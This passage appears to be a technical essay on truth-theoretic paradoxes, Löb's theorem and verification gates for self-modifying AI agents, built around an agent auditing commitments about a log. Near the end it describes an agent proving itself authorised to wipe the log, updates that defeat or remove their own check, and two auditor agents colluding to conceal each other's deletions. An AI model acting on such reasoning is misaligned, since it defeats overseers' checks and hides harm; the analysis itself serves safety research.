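According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics*, R# can carry out this argument itself, so it proves its own non-triviality. Longer cycles rule out other false equations. A cycle of three numbers, for example, shows that R# does not prove 0 = 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* concludes that any contradictions in R# could not affect numerical calculations.

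The argument does not show that R# is free of contradictions. Meyer (1996), in *Kurt Gödel and the Consistency of R##*, concedes that proving this is still "annoyingly (and ineluctably) non-constructive". Weber points out that the argument also does not show that R# proves its own soundness. Nor does it rule out R# proving false general claims. "Every number is the successor of some number" is false, because 0 is not a successor, but the sentence is at least true in every cycle, so the cycles cannot show that R# does not prove it. Many safety claims, such as "no step of this program deletes a file", are general in the same way.

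Priest describes inconsistent arithmetics that prove more about themselves. To build a simple one, choose a large number n and merge it with every larger number. An equation is true if it holds for some of the merged numbers, and false if it fails for some, so "n = n + 1" is both true and false. All the truths of ordinary arithmetic remain at least true, but 0 = 1 is only false. Since only finitely many numbers are left, a program can decide whether any sentence is at least true, and a list of axioms can yield every sentence that is. Call this system Y, and let □S now mean that Y proves S.

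Ordinary arithmetic can reproduce the program's calculation, so it proves □S if Y proves S, and "not □S" if Y does not. Y contains everything that ordinary arithmetic proves, so in either case it proves "not □S or S", which is how its own reflection principle, □S → S, is understood here. By Löb's theorem, a classical system that proved every instance of its own reflection principle would prove every sentence, but Y does not prove 0 = 1. With a truth predicate added, a system like Y can also prove itself sound.

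Priest warns that when Y proves "Y does not prove S", it may also prove "Y proves S", even when S is 0 = 1. Suppose the code numbers of "0 = 0" and "0 = 1" are both larger than n, so that Y treats them as the same number. Y proves that it proves 0 = 0, and hence that it proves 0 = 1. It also proves that it does not prove 0 = 1. A larger n would keep the two codes apart, but "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1" would still cover the merged number, among others, so it might still be a glut.

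The agent therefore gets the implication it lacked, □Safe(a) → Safe(a), for every action a, but cannot rely on it. If □Safe(a) is a glut, the implication is at least true even when Safe(a) is only false. So before inferring that a is safe, the agent must reject the possibility that □Safe(a) is a glut. That requires confidence that Y's statements about its own proofs are consistent, which is close to the assurance the agent was looking for.

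Shapiro (2002) raises a related objection in *Incompleteness and Inconsistency*. Shapiro's system PA* combines ordinary arithmetic with Priest's semantics and a truth predicate. It proves its own soundness, but it also proves and refutes some of the same sentences of pure arithmetic. Anyone who believes PA* is sound must therefore accept that some number both is and is not the code of a particular proof. Shapiro calls this "a bitter pill", since checking whether a number codes a proof is mechanical.

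Priest accepts the conclusion. He replies that in LP, verifying a sentence and verifying its negation are separate tasks, and both can succeed. For example, if the proof has the code 37 and 37 ≠ 37, which can be true in an inconsistent arithmetic, then 37 is also not its code. He adds that inconsistencies may arise only for numbers too large to have any human meaning, and that ink marks on paper need not share the inconsistent properties of the abstract proofs they represent.

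These replies show that the position is coherent, but they do not make the system's proofs about itself reassuring. On Priest's account, "Y does not prove S" can be true even though Y proves S. Suppose an agent wants to be sure its successor will never find a proof that wiping the log is safe. It needs a statement that rules out such a proof. Meyer's two-number model does rule out a proof of 0 = 1, because someone who reasons classically can check the model from outside R#.

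## Can the agent say that a verdict is missing?

A supervisor who reads the agent's log needs to know which commitments are met, which are not, and which have no verdict. At the least fixed point, when the log is clean, C, D and E have no verdict. Anyone who has followed Kripke's construction can say so in English, but the agent has difficulty saying it because it must use the language that the construction interprets.

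The obvious entry is "Neither D nor 'not D' is met". Because truth is transparent, "D is not met" can be replaced with "not D", and "'not D' is not met" with "not not D", which is just D. The entry therefore amounts to "not D, and D". Under Kleene's rules this is undefined, and replacing D with another sentence can't make it true. As Beall (2007) points out in *Prolegomenon to future revenge*, nobody can truly call a sentence gappy in such a language, so the agent can never confirm that it lacks a verdict. It can confirm that it has one, because "Either A or 'not A' is met" is true whenever A has a verdict.

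Better wording would not help, because no sentence M is true at exactly those fixed points where C has no verdict. Such an M would be true at the least fixed point, where C has no verdict. But whatever is true there is true at every other fixed point, so M would also be true at the ones where C is true.

Supervaluation makes the problem worse in one respect, because an agent using its strictest version would record that either D or "not D" is met, although neither ever enters the extension.

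### Adding a word for "not true"

A designer might simply add the missing word. Let ∼S be true if S is false or undefined, and false if S is true. Unlike Kleene's "not", this operator always returns a verdict. "∼(C is met) and ∼('not C' is met)" would then be true, which is the entry the supervisor wants. But someone can now add another commitment to the list:

- (V) Commitment V is false or undefined.

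V is a strengthened liar, a liar sentence aimed at the very category that was meant to hold liars. In symbols it is ∼Met(⌜V⌝), and if nobody types it, the diagonal lemma supplies an equivalent sentence. There are three statuses to try:

| Suppose V is | "V is met" is then | ∼(V is met), which is V, is then |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | false |
| false | false | true |
| undefined | undefined | true |

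No row ends with the status it began with, so the language has no fixed point. If the agent runs Kripke's procedure anyway, V becomes true in the first round, false in the second, and keeps alternating. The agent also loses the guarantee that early verdicts are final, which was the main practical advantage of Kleene's rules.

Renaming the category does not help. Beall illustrates this with an invented category, "bugger", for liar sentences. If being a bugger implies not being true, then calling D a bugger implies that D is not true. That is D itself, so D is true. If a bugger can be true, the problem returns with the sentence "This sentence is either not true or a bugger". Given that every sentence is true, not true or a bugger, this one is either both true and not true, or a true bugger. A theory can consistently accept true buggers, but a supervisor can then no longer infer from the label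 that something is wrong with the commitment. An agent that used "deferred" as its label would have to accept that some deferred commitments are met.

### "Only true"

An agent that uses gluts has the reverse problem. It can report that D is both true and false, because "D is met and 'not D' is met" is at least true, but it can't report that A is *only* true. If it writes "A is met, and 'not A' is not met", this reduces to A by transparency, so the agent can assert it. But the same entry for D reduces to D, which the agent can also assert, so the entry doesn't distinguish A from D. Writing "A is not both true and false" doesn't help either, because it is an instance of the law of non-contradiction and is at least true whatever sentence replaces A.

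This omission is serious for dialetheists. Beall notes that their position is rational only if at least some sentences are just true. A supervisor also needs to distinguish a commitment that is only met from one that is both met and violated.

Suppose the designer adds an operator that makes "S is only true" true and not false when S is only true, and only false in every other case. The new liar is:

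- (W) Commitment W is not only true.

If W is only true, then what W states is only false. If W is both true and false, or only false, then "W is only true" is only false, so W, which denies this, is only true. Again no status fits. A dialetheist can't accept W as another glut, because the new operator never produces gluts. Chartier (2011), in *Tarski's Threat to the T-Schema*, concludes that Priest's logic LP stays open to such paradoxes unless one moves to infinitely many truth values or radically revises the theory in which LP is described.

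### Why both repairs fail

A single argument, which Beall sets out, covers V and W. Let ΦS be any way of saying that S is not true. Call Φ exhaustive if "S or ΦS" holds for every S, and exclusive if S and ΦS together imply everything. Suppose also that the agent may infer S from "S is met" and the reverse, and may argue by cases. Then:

1. Let Z be the sentence Φ(Z is met).
2. Either Z is met, or Φ(Z is met), because Φ is exhaustive.
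3. Suppose Z is met. Then Z follows, and Z is Φ(Z is met). Since Φ is exclusive, everything follows.
4. Suppose Φ(Z is met). That is Z, so Z is met. Everything follows again.
5. Everything follows in both cases, so everything follows.

Each theory so far avoids this by giving something up. In Kleene's logic, "not" is exclusive but not exhaustive, and the reverse holds in LP. With supervaluation, "not" is both, but an agent that has only supposed Z, as in an argument by cases, cannot infer "Z is met". KF keeps the classical "not" but drops the inference from S to "S is met" altogether.

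The argument also limits partial substitutes. If the agent has an "if" that lets it infer B from A and "if A then B", it can mark A as only true by asserting "If 'not A' is met, then 0 = 1". This guarantees that A is only true, because a glut would let the agent infer 0 = 1. But "if S, then 0 = 1" is exclusive, so it can't also be exhaustive, and for some sentences S the agent can assert neither S nor the conditional.

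If the agent's language has no word for "not true" in the sense its designers use to explain the theory, the agent can't record that a verdict is missing, even though its designers can see that it is. But adding the word brings the paradox back. Philosophers call this a revenge problem, and Beall regards it more as a sign of how hard the original liar problem is than as a separate difficulty.

One response is to stop classifying liar sentences at all. Beall remarks that this quietism avoids revenge problems but explains neither truth nor the paradoxes. An agent that took this approach would leave blank lines in its log, and a supervisor could not tell whether the agent had found no verdict or had not looked.

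### Leaving the report to a richer language

Kripke conceded that his language can't describe its own gaps. The liar sentence is not true, in the sense that the procedure never makes it true, but only a metalanguage can express this, and he admitted that needing one may be a weakness of the theory. He defended the theory by distinguishing "true" from terms such as "grounded" and "paradoxical". People used "true" long before philosophers reflected on how it works, and the other terms belong to that reflection, so his fixed points could still model ordinary language as it was beforehand.

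The defence suits ordinary speakers better than it suits the agent, whose job includes reporting on its own checks. In practice the concession would mean adding an auditor, a second program with a richer language. In the auditor's language, the agent's "met" has a definite extension and anti-extension, and whatever is in neither has no verdict. The auditor can record that C, D and E are in neither, but it can't do the same for its own verdicts, and adding a second auditor would only repeat the problem one level up. According to Beall, the philosopher Roy Cook concludes that the notion of a truth value is open-ended, so that any definite collection of truth values leads to another truth value outside it.

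This method records the missing verdicts, but in a richer language than the agent's own. Merging the two programs would not fix this, because the merged agent would use the richer language and have gaps there that it could not report.

KF lets the agent state the outside view in its own language. It proves that D is not met, and the axioms in its table also imply that "not D" is not met. So an agent that reasons in KF can report that D has no verdict, a report that could not be true in Kleene's language. This works only for verdicts that are missing at every fixed point, because KF describes all fixed points at once. C is true at some fixed points, and "not E" is true at others, so KF can't prove that either C or E lacks a verdict.

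Another defect of the entry about D is that it is not itself met. In *Field's Logic of Truth*, Vann McGee describes a deep divide in Kripke's theory between what we want to say and what we can say if we assert only what is true. The theory is motivated by the wish to say that the liar sentence is neither true nor false, and we can prove this from outside the theory. Yet the claim is not true by the theory's own standard, so McGee finds the theory in a disturbing sense self-refuting.

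The philosopher Tim Maudlin accepts this result and changes the rules of assertion. On his view, one should assert that the liar is not true, even though that assertion is not true either. Beall reports that Maudlin admits his rules face a new paradox, the sentence "This sentence is not properly assertible under the rules", but considers it a discomfort and no threat to the notion of truth. The paradox is probably tolerable in a log. If the agent's rules forbid it to enter the sentence "The rules forbid this entry", then the sentence is true and the log omits one truth. A more serious problem is that the agent needs two standards, one for what it may write down and one for which commitments are met, and a supervisor who assumes they coincide will misread every report of a gap.

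### "Determinately"

Field tried to keep a single language. In the abstract of *A revenge-immune solution to the semantic paradoxes* (2003), he claims that every instance of the truth schema will hold, that the language can include its own metalanguage, and that it can represent how liar sentences are defective. He adds a new conditional, "→", to Kripke's language and uses it to define "determinately".

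The construction starts at stage 0, where every sentence of the form A → B is undefined. The agent builds Kripke's least fixed point from this and uses it to reassess the conditionals. The statuses rank from false, through undefined, to true. A → B is true at the next stage if A ranks no higher than B at the current stage, and false otherwise. The agent then builds a new fixed point, and repeats the process into infinite stages. At an infinite stage, a conditional takes the value that all sufficiently late earlier stages would give it, and is undefined if those stages disagree. The agent may assert whatever is true from some stage onwards.

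"Determinately S" means "S and (0 = 0 → S)". Since 0 = 0 is always true, the conditional is true only if S was true at the previous stage. So after any ordinary step, "determinately S" is true if S is true now and was true one stage earlier.

Commitment D is undefined at every stage, so "0 = 0 → D" is false from stage 1 onwards, and so is "determinately D". The agent can therefore assert "D is not determinately met". The same reasoning applies to "not D", to C and E, and to their negations. If the log is clean, the agent can record in its own language that A and B are determinately met and that, for each of C, D and E, neither the commitment nor its negation is determinately met. No other approach so far lets the agent report correctly on the whole original list without asserting something that is not met.

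A new liar follows at once. Let D₁ be the sentence "D₁ is not determinately met". It starts out undefined, and from then on its status alternates:

| Stage | D₁ | "D₁ is determinately met" | "D₁ is determinately determinately met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| 1 | true | false | false |
| 2 | undefined | undefined | false |
| 3 | true | false | false |

D₁ was undefined at stage 0, so at stage 1 it can't yet be determinately met, which makes it true. At stage 2 it is undefined, because it was true at stage 1 and so now depends only on its own present status, as D does. The agent can never assert that D₁ is not determinately met, because that would be asserting D₁. But the last column stays false, so the agent can assert that D₁ is not *determinately determinately* met.

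Another liar, D₂, denies that it is determinately determinately met, and the agent needs a third "determinately" to report on it. The agent can use the truth predicate to combine all the finite repetitions into one stronger operator, but that operator has its own liar, and the agent can then repeat the new operator in turn. Welch, in *On Field's "Saving Truth from Paradox"*, describes this hierarchy of determinateness as Field's analysis of what makes liars defective.

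The hierarchy can't end in an operator that means "has a verdict" for every commitment. If "S has a verdict" were always either true or false, then "not (S, and S has a verdict)" would be false when S is true, and true when S is false or undefined. That compound would be both exhaustive and exclusive, so Beall's argument would apply again. The agent can therefore report many missing verdicts one by one, each with a strong enough operator, but it has no single expression that means "this commitment has no verdict" in every case. When it meets an unfamiliar commitment, it may also not know how many repetitions are needed.

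Finding the right operator requires proofs, but McGee points out that Field does not give explicit rules for the logic of his conditional. One has to check whether a principle holds in every model of the construction, which is laborious and may not succeed. McGee also shows that the set of valid sentences is too complex for any system of rules to capture completely. An agent could still use a list of principles that designers had proved correct, but it would be unable to identify some missing verdicts for lack of a proof.

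### Liars that the hierarchy misses

Philip Welch, a set theorist, later proved that there are sentences whose defect no operator in the hierarchy can classify. He showed that each stage of Field's construction in effect carries a record of earlier stages. A sentence can use that record to diagonalise past every determinateness operator that the model can define, much as D₁ diagonalises past the first. Welch calls these sentences "ineffable liars" and presents them as a response to Field's claim that the conditional protects the theory from revenge.

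How much damage the ineffable sentences do is disputed. The philosopher Chris Scambler gave a somewhat more general account of the phenomenon and argued that the sentences are less like liars than Welch's presentation suggests. Field set out to explain how liars are defective, so if the ineffable sentences are only loosely related to liars, his explanation may not have to cover them. Scambler also identified open technical problems whose solution would clarify what the result means.

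The agent's supervisor has less reason to be reassured, because a commitment whose status the agent can't report leaves a gap in the log whether or not it resembles "This sentence is not true". But nobody is likely to write an ineffable liar by accident, whereas a stray cross-reference is enough to produce D. An agent with Field's operators could handle the common cases and would fail only on sentences that take a specialist to construct.

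### Is there anything left to report?

Field and others reply that the critics demand something no language needs. The classification of D as "undefined" comes from a mathematical model built in classical set theory. Beall calls it "too easy revenge" to show merely that the model's language can't express "not true in this model". That notion makes no sense apart from the model, and the builder may have intended the model only to show how "true" can behave consistently. A critic has to show that the missing notion corresponds to something we can really express.

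McGee grounds Field's position in the purpose of truth. On Field's mature view, "true" is a logical device that lets people say things like "everything she asserted is true" without repeating her assertions. Field's construction proves only that adding this device yields no new claims in the rest of the language. He doesn't use it to discover which sentences are really true, so, unlike Kripke, he does not end up with a theory that proves things it declares untrue.

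Several of the critics whose papers Beall introduces are not satisfied. Priest argues that unless "has the value true" is a real notion, Field has given no reason to think that we can use the model to determine which arguments are really valid. Agustín Rayo and Welch argue that a sufficiently rich higher-order language can characterise the intended interpretation of Field's language, and that this notion would cause a contradiction if Field's language could express it. Rossi (2019), in *Model-theoretic semantics and revenge paradoxes*, argues against Field that paradoxes built from a theory's models can reveal genuine limits on what its language can express.

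A more radical reply is that the idea of an operator that is both exhaustive and exclusive makes no sense. Defenders of this reply can accept Beall's argument as a proof that no language contains such an operator, just as one accepts a proof that there is no largest number. Critics can't refute them just by pointing to their own use of "not true", since the dispute is about whether that phrase means what the critics think it means. But Beall says that defenders must also explain why the notion seems so clear. They can answer that people generalise from ordinary cases. Kleene's "not" is both exhaustive and exclusive for sentences about files and deletions, and it is natural to assume that this holds for all sentences.

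The explanation is plausible for human speakers. The notion is harder to dismiss for an agent that stores its verdicts in a table, because each cell contains "met", "not met" or nothing, and a program can check which. The agent can record "The cell for D is empty". If it adds the commitment "The cell for this commitment does not contain 'met'" and leaves the cell empty, the commitment is correct, but writing "met" in the cell would make it incorrect. The table therefore doesn't mark a correct commitment as met, which is not a contradiction.

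The agent can report an empty cell in its own language, provided that "has 'met' in its cell" and "is met" are different predicates. The agent learns from an empty cell only that its procedure has produced no verdict so far, much as it might learn that it has no proof. It does not learn that no verdict exists, and for most purposes a supervisor would want to know whether there is no verdict or the procedure just hasn't produced one yet.

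### Sorting the paradoxes within one model

Kripke's definitions separate C from D by comparing fixed points, so they use many interpretations of the language. They do not cover V, which has no fixed point. Lorenzo Rossi has proposed a theory that interprets ordinary and paradoxical sentences within a single model. It divides the paradoxical ones into three kinds: those that behave like liars, those that behave like truth-tellers, and revenge sentences.

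The kinds of sentence differ in which of the three statuses satisfy the rules. All three do for a truth-teller such as C, only "undefined" does for D, and none does for V. This approach treats V as one more kind of sentence that the theory has to describe, whereas Kripke had to keep the operator ∼ out of the language. It also suits a designer who wants to scan a list of commitments for problems before deploying the agent, since V would get its own diagnosis instead of stopping the scan.

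But the classification helps the agent's own log only if the agent can use it. Suppose the agent's language had a predicate for each category, definitely true or false of every sentence, and let V₁ be "V₁ belongs to some category other than 'true'". If V₁ is classified as a revenge sentence, what it states is correct. But if the agent can infer from any sentence that the sentence is true, V₁ moves into the category "true", and what it states becomes incorrect. The agent would have to give up that inference for revenge sentences, much as KF does for D, or leave the classification to the designer.

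Chartier describes a different single theory, by Hannes Leitgeb and Welch, which is in some sense immune to revenge because only grounded sentences can be true or false in it. Chartier thinks groundedness is too strict a condition for a sentence to be meaningful or true. On the agent's list, this condition would exclude E along with C and D whenever the log is clean, though there is a good case for marking E as not met.

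## What should the agent do when its check returns no verdict?

An agent either carries out a plan or doesn't, even if the commitment that the plan depends on stays undefined forever. Suppose the agent runs a check that approves a plan if its commitment is met, rejects it if the commitment's negation is met, and otherwise returns no verdict. The agent then needs a default rule for undecided plans, which could be to refuse them, carry them out, or hand them to someone else.

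When the log is clean, a plan whose commitment is C, D or E gets no verdict at Kripke's least fixed point. An agent that acts only with approval then drops the plan, while an agent that acts unless the check rejects the plan carries it out. Refusing is usually safer, but it is a safe default only if nothing bad happens without the plan. If a faulty program is about to delete the log, and the plan to stop it contains an accidental cross-reference to D, an agent that refuses the plan loses the log. A designer can sometimes make refusal safe, for example by keeping the log read-only until the check approves a change.

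An agent that hands its plan to a supervisor may wait hours for an answer. It must still act or refrain in the meantime, so it also needs one of the other two rules.

### A plan that defeats its own check

Let Q be a program that runs the agent's check on Q's own code. If the check approves Q, Q stops without doing anything. Otherwise, Q backs up the log. Such a program exists because Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program compute with its own code. In practice, an update could call the agent's review tool. Q's commitment is "If the agent runs Q, Q backs up the log".

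| Result of the check | What Q does when run | Q's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| approved | nothing | false |
| rejected | backs up the log | true |
| no verdict | backs up the log | true |

Approving Q and rejecting Q would both be mistakes, so a check that makes no mistakes returns no verdict on Q. Anyone who knows this can work out that Q's commitment is true. Q is the strengthened liar V written as a program, but it doesn't cause a contradiction because "the check did not approve Q" describes a program's output, not a truth value.

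When the check returns no verdict on Q, an agent that runs only approved actions misses a useful backup, while an agent that runs anything not rejected gets it. Proceeding therefore does better on Q, but refusing does better on a slightly different program, Q*, which consults both the check and the agent's default rule. Q* deletes the log if the two together let it run, and would back up the log if they don't. An accurate check returns no verdict on Q* under either default rule. The agent that refuses still misses a backup, but the agent that proceeds loses its log.

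A supervisor can safely let Q run, because Q consults only the check. With Q*, it matters who the supervisor is. If the supervisor is another program that Q* can run, the check and the supervisor form one larger decision procedure, which Q* also defeats. Q* cannot calculate a human's decision in advance, and a human who reads its code can refuse to let it run.

### Keeping the default out of the predicate

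A designer might want to build the refusing rule into the predicate itself, so that every commitment without a verdict counts as not met. Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*, in effect do this. They propose a "transparency" predicate for the true statements that a system discloses, and they want to leave it undefined for paradoxical statements, as Kripke did with truth. But the operator they print, which they take to be Kripke's, is

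N(X) = {"S is true" : S is in X} ∪ {"S is not true" : S is not in X}.

The operator N is not monotone, although they call it monotone. A monotone operator's output never loses anything when its input grows. If X is empty, N(X) contains "'0 = 0' is not true", but adding 0 = 0 to X removes that sentence from N(X). The theorem they rely on for a least fixed point therefore does not apply. If the language contains D, the sentence "D is not true", then N has no fixed point, because D belongs to N(X) exactly when it does not belong to X.

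In their prose description of the procedure, Alpay and Alakkad let "S is transparent" either stay undetermined or count as false while S has no verdict. The first option is monotone and gives Kripke's construction. Under the second, "A is transparent" would be false until the agent had read the log and true afterwards, so the agent could no longer rely on early verdicts. The default rule therefore belongs in the program that reads the verdicts, where it affects what the agent does but not which sentences are met.

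### What an automatic gate cannot do

*The Self-Improvement Problem* generalises the trick behind Q to any gate, a program that decides which updates an agent may install. The current agent and the proposed update are programs with code numbers p and q. A true score J, which may be uncomputable, measures how good a program is. The gate V(p, q) always finishes, and returns 1 to accept the update or 0 to reject it. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, meaning updates with J(q) > J(p), and complete if it accepts all of them.

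No gate can accept every improvement and reject every other update. The proof scores a program 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 if it outputs something else or never finishes. Let p be a program that outputs 0. By the recursion theorem, there is a program q that computes V(p, q), the gate's verdict on replacing p with q, and then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate is therefore wrong either way, because q is no better than p if accepted and an improvement if rejected. The same construction works for any score that depends only on what programs do and that ranks at least one possible behaviour above another. The paper concedes that this result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which says that no program can decide any nontrivial property of what other programs compute, but its proof also constructs a specific update that the gate misjudges.

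The theorem applies to gates that always accept or reject, and a check that may return no verdict can avoid every error. But adding a default rule turns the check into such a gate, so choosing the default means choosing between two kinds of error. If the check's approvals are always correct, refusing every update it doesn't approve makes a sound gate, which must miss some improvements. If its rejections are always correct, accepting every update it doesn't reject makes a complete gate, which must accept some updates that are not improvements.

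A gate that accepts only proven updates, like the Gödel machine's, is sound but misses infinitely many improvements. No program can list every improvement, because p may score 0 by never finishing, and there is no general way to confirm that a program will never finish. But a program can list every update that has a proof. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to that list would make it complete, which is impossible.

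Even a search that only has to find one improvement, rather than judge every update, can fail. Suppose a search program receives a list of proposals and must return an improvement if the list contains one. Let the first proposal be a program that outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 otherwise, and let every other proposal be p itself. If the search picks the first proposal, that proposal is not an improvement. If the search picks p or nothing, the first proposal is an improvement that the search missed.

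Randomness doesn't help either. If a gate flips coins, always finishes, and errs with probability at most 1/3 on every update, a deterministic program can try every possible coin sequence and take the majority answer. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which cannot exist. Hiding the gate's code prevents an attacker from directly constructing an update the gate fails on, but such an update still exists, and a record of past acceptances and rejections can help the attacker find it. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is not a program. They therefore don't exclude the rule of handing cases over, though this doesn't show that the human will judge them well.

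### Time limits and drift

Guarantees are possible again if the gate evaluates only what programs do within a time limit. Given a fixed number of proposals, it can run each for T steps and return the first that scores higher than p. An update like q no longer works, because it would have to run the whole search within its own T steps. The search takes longer than that, so the update times out and scores 0.

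The guarantee then covers only the score under the time limit, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows how far that score can drift from the true one. An agent might solve all of twenty tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, so its test score is 0 and its true score is 20. The first update solves one task quickly, still solves eighteen slowly, and fails the last. The gate accepts the update because the test score rises to 1, but the true score falls to 19. Each later update turns two more slow successes into one fast success and one failure. After ten updates, the test score has risen to 10 and the true score has fallen to 10.

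This happens because the test counts an unfinished task as a failure, when it should count it as a missing verdict. It requires neither self-reference nor an attacker. If the gate recorded unfinished tasks as undefined, its results would show only that the original agent's true score lay between 0 and 20 and the first update's between 1 and 19. Neither is clearly better, so an agent that refuses unapproved updates would keep the original, but it would also turn down many updates that really were faster and no worse. The paper suggests periodically repeating the test with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. It is an open question how fast the drift can grow if the proposals adapt to the schedule of longer tests.

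### Tests instead of proofs

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that current self-improving systems rely on statistical estimates and benchmarks instead of proof. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code and is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, depends on external benchmarks. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) likewise contrasts Gödel machines with systems that edit their code for benchmark gains "without proof obligations".

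Yudkowsky objected that the errors of tests accumulate over many rewrites. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by setting an error budget for the whole series of updates. For example, the gate might allow a 0.5% risk of error on the first update, 0.25% on the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 1%. If the statistical tests are valid, this limits the chance of *ever* accepting an update that is not an improvement. But as the allowance shrinks, the tests become stricter and good updates are less likely to pass. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) shows that, under most practical risk budgets, a gate that classifies updates as safe or unsafe cannot both keep its total risk bounded and go on accepting improvements indefinitely, though a gate that verifies updates does far better.

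*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) sets a weaker goal. Its gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that make the agent unacceptably worse. The gate compares each candidate with the current version on a sample of tasks and keeps a running measure of the evidence, which starts at 1, rises when the candidate does better and falls when it does worse. It accepts the candidate if the measure reaches a threshold, such as 20 for an error level of 5%. If the tasks run out first, it rejects the candidate and keeps the current version.

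A "greedy" gate accepts any candidate update with a higher score. In experiments with two language models on three benchmarks, an average of 45.59% of the updates it accepted were actually inferior. With TRUST the figure was 2.78%, and the agents' final scores improved by an average of 24.84 percentage points, more than with any other gate tested. TRUST is therefore a good choice for changes that an agent can undo, such as edits to a prompt. But at that rate, about 28 of every thousand accepted updates would still be inferior, and one of them might do something that can't be undone, such as wiping the log.

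### Updates that change the check

An update may also alter the check or the default rule. Zhang and colleagues study programs that read their own source code, simulate it for a limited time, evaluate the result and rewrite themselves. They prove that some sequence of rewrites can turn such a program into any other. A safety rule in the program's source is therefore not guaranteed to survive, because a rewrite can also change the code that enforces it. The proof shows that a dangerous sequence exists, but not that a given agent will follow it. They recommend enforcing safety rules from outside the program, with a human veto and regular audits.

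The choice of default also matters when an update would remove the check and the check returns no verdict on that update. An agent that acts only if the check approves will refuse the update and keep its check, while an agent that acts unless the check rejects will install the update and have no check from then on.

In the algebraic model in Perrier's *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026), if an update changes the distinctions a system uses to describe itself, the system's new description of itself generally differs from an updated copy of its old one. This could happen to the agent if an update redefined "deletion" to exclude overwriting. The new version might then mark A as met for a log that the old version would have marked as a failure, and each would be right by its own definition.

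Perrier compares this situation to the liar paradox on the scale of a whole system. The comparison is loose, because two descriptions that disagree are not a contradiction, but the problem still matters in practice. Perrier notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine changes part of the framework that evaluates it but still keeps something fixed. To compare its versions, an agent should also keep the definitions in its standards fixed, or at least judge each update by the old definitions before adopting new ones.

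### Approvals that make themselves true

With some plans, the agent's approval makes the commitment true. Suppose the agent commits, "I will back up the log," and backs it up exactly when it judges this commitment to be met. Either judgement would be correct, so the commitment is a truth-teller like C, and Kripke's least fixed point leaves it undefined. The agent's default rule then determines whether the commitment turns out true, because an agent that refuses without approval makes no backup, while one that proceeds does.

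An agent that acts on proofs may never need the default. Suppose it backs up the log exactly when it proves that it will. It can prove that such a proof would lead to the backup, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The same reasoning shows that two FairBots, programs that each cooperate if they can prove the other will, cooperate with each other.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length. It plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If two copies judged each other by Kripke's least fixed point, each verdict would depend on the other, so neither copy would reach one and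 both would defect. When they search for proofs instead, they cooperate once the length limit is large enough. DupocBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its formal system proves only true statements.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in the proof language Lean, though some of these results depend on an open question about the length of proofs. According to Levine, finding an explicit limit on proof length that guarantees cooperation is an open problem. If the limit is too low, the programs find no proof and defect by default.

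CupodBot has the opposite default and cooperates unless it proves that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots nevertheless do worse than two DupocBots, because both defect. If a short enough proof that both defect exists, each finds it and defects, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists once the length limit is large enough. In both games, the programs find the proof they search for and never use their defaults.

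The same reasoning can lead the agent to approve something harmful. Suppose the agent's rules count an action as authorised once the agent has approved it, and the agent approves whatever it can prove to be authorised. It can then prove "if I can prove that wiping the log is authorised, it is authorised". By Löb's theorem, it can prove that wiping the log is authorised, so it approves the wipe. Alpay and Alakkad warn of this hazard and recommend requiring independent justification for every claim. Their printed proof is faulty because it infers a statement from the fact that the statement implies itself, but Löb's theorem supports their conclusion. The argument fails for a standard about the log itself, such as "this action leaves no deletions", because approval cannot make that true.

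Two agents can also approve each other's misconduct. Suppose two versions of the agent audit each other, and each conceals the other's deletions if it can prove that the other will do the same. Both will then conceal the deletions, by the same argument as for DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues treat such cooperation as a model of collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, programs that knew more about each other could sustain more cooperation. A designer who wants honest audits may therefore need to limit what the auditors can learn about each other's code.

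## Do gaps let an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does?

If approving a claim makes it true, the agent doesn't need to trust anyone's reasoning. But approving a claim about the log doesn't change what the log contains. When a successor reports that it has proved an action safe, the agent must decide whether the report is enough. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system F proves "if F proves S, then S" only for sentences S that it already proves. Since gaps keep the liar paradox from producing a contradiction, one might hope that they also loosen this restriction.

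### Four ways to know that a proof exists

Weaver's (2013) *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* describes four situations, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In each, a machine that reasons in F may act once it has proved S. It seems to know enough to act, but its rules don't let it.

In "naturalistic trust", the agent builds an assistant that also reasons in F and reports when it has proved S. The agent then knows that F proves S, but it can't infer S from this. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the proof is valid.

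"Reflective trust" concerns the agent's own future proofs. Suppose S is "F has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". The agent can show quickly that F proves S. If no such proof of 0 = 1 exists, an exhaustive search would amount to a proof of S, and if one exists, F proves everything, including S. But the search would take far too long, so the agent is not allowed to act on S even though it knows that it could prove S.

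A designer can fix both cases by changing the rule for acting so that □S ("F proves S") permits any action that S permits. This builds trust in F into the rule, but the agent still can't prove S.

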